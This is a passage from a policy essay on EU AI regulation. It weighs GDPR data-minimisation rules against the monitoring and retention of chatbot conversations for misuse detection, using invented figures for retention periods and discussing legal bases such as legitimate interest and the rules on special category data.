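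Data protection regulators should therefore take the lead where the harm comes through information about people, as with stalking, sexual deepfakes and hijacked inboxes, and leave the testing of dangerous capabilities to the AI Office. This division only works if the regulators and the AI Office can share information. The amended AI Act lets national authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documents from market surveillance authorities, and requires the two to cooperate. But it restricts the use of information that the AI Office collects about the AI systems it supervises to the purposes of the Act. In July 2026 the EDPB called for a clear legal basis for regulators to share information across different laws, according to the page for the Croatian authority AZOP's *DMA and GDPR* notice. Creating that legal basis would probably take the least effort of the reforms discussed here.

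### Reading conversations to catch misuse

Privacy review and safety review have so far mostly covered separate issues, but their aims conflict in one area, the monitoring of chatbot conversations. To catch someone using its chatbot to plan an attack, a developer has to examine conversations and keep some of them. The GDPR, however, requires the developer to collect no more personal data than it needs and to delete the data when it no longer needs them.

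Keeping conversations helps detect misuse that may not be visible in any single one. For example, a person might ask about a fertiliser in March, a timer in April and a railway timetable in May. People planning harm also have the most reason to delete their conversations. But millions of people use chatbots to talk about private matters such as a divorce, a rash or a debt, and a thief, a court or an employee might read any conversation that is stored.

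Under its consumer terms of August 2025, Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if users let it train on them, and otherwise for about 30 days. If its software flags a conversation as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. One reason the company gave when it introduced the five-year period was that systems for detecting misuse improve when they can learn from data collected over a longer time.

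A data protection officer would want to separate the purposes for keeping a conversation, because training a better chatbot and catching someone who is building a bomb may justify different retention periods. The score kept for seven years is small and contains none of the user's words, but it records that they once looked dangerous, which could hurt them more than the conversation would.

The ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems without adequate safeguards. The amendment's preamble lists "abuse detection mechanisms" among the possible safeguards, but it also says that following up cases of misuse must comply fully with privacy and data protection law, without explaining how.

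Legitimate interest is the most likely legal basis. The EDPB has accepted it as a possible basis when online platforms voluntarily look for illegal content, and respondents to its consultation welcomed this, according to the EDPB's report on the responses (2026). The reasoning carries over reasonably well to chatbots, although they aren't social networks and much of what a safety team looks for isn't illegal to ask. The developer still has to show that the monitoring is necessary and that users' rights don't override it, and an impact assessment is the natural place to show this.

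### Settling the retention period

Suppose the Dublin company's users have 10 million conversations a month, and its software flags 10,000 of them, of which 200 involve serious misuse. (These figures are invented.) One of the other 9,800 is from the nurse in Lyon, who was worried about a patient's prescription and asked how much insulin would be fatal.

If the company keeps every flagged conversation for two years, it will hold 240,000 at a time, and 98% of them will be innocent. Suppose instead that staff review each one within a month and clear 9,000 of every month's 10,000 for deletion. The company then holds about 33,000, made up of the latest month's 10,000 and 1,000 from each of the 23 months before. A sample check shows that the reviewers wrongly clear 10 of the 200 serious cases each month. The assessor can now state that review would leave 207,000 fewer conversations in storage but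 miss 10 serious cases a month.

The drawback of keeping less data is that the company has to read more of it. Under the second plan, somebody opens the nurse's conversation, whereas under the first it might sit unread until the company deletes it. The company could have another model screen conversations first and send only doubtful cases to a person. It could also look for patterns without opening individual conversations. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, groups conversations by topic and shows analysts summaries of the groups. Anthropic reported using it to find a network of accounts producing spam. However, a lone attacker's conversations won't show up as a group.

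To decide how long to keep conversations that nobody flagged, the company can look at past cases. Suppose it has confirmed 50 cases of serious misuse, and investigators could have solved 38 of them with the previous 30 days of conversations, 46 with 90 days and 49 with a year. Keeping conversations for 90 days instead of 30 would have let investigators solve eight more cases, but increased the number stored from 10 million to 30 million. Keeping them for a year would have let investigators solve another three and increased the number stored to about 120 million.

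The choice also depends on how severe the eight extra cases were. If they were spam, 30 days is long enough. If one was a person assembling instructions for a pathogen, the company has a serious argument for 90 days, though it should first try keeping only a short note on accounts that ask about a few very dangerous subjects. The decision needs both the safety team's judgment of the severity and the privacy team's judgment of how much the longer storage would harm privacy. Whatever period the teams choose, the company should keep the stored safety data out of its training data, record who opens it, and give people a way to contest a flag.

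The law on special category data is an obstacle that no company can remove. Flagged conversations are full of such data, because people in trouble write about their health, beliefs and sex lives. Legitimate interest is not enough to justify using it unless an exception also applies. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, and the 2026 amendment extended this permission to other developers and to organisations that use AI. The conditions include strict access controls, a ban on passing the data on and deletion once the work is done. The amendment added no similar permission for detecting misuse. A developer that reads a flagged conversation about someone's psychosis to find out whether that person is dangerous therefore has a weaker legal footing than one that uses the person's diagnosis to check a hiring tool for bias. Legislators could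 fix this by adding an article on serious misuse that copies most of these conditions and includes a short list of the dangers that qualify.
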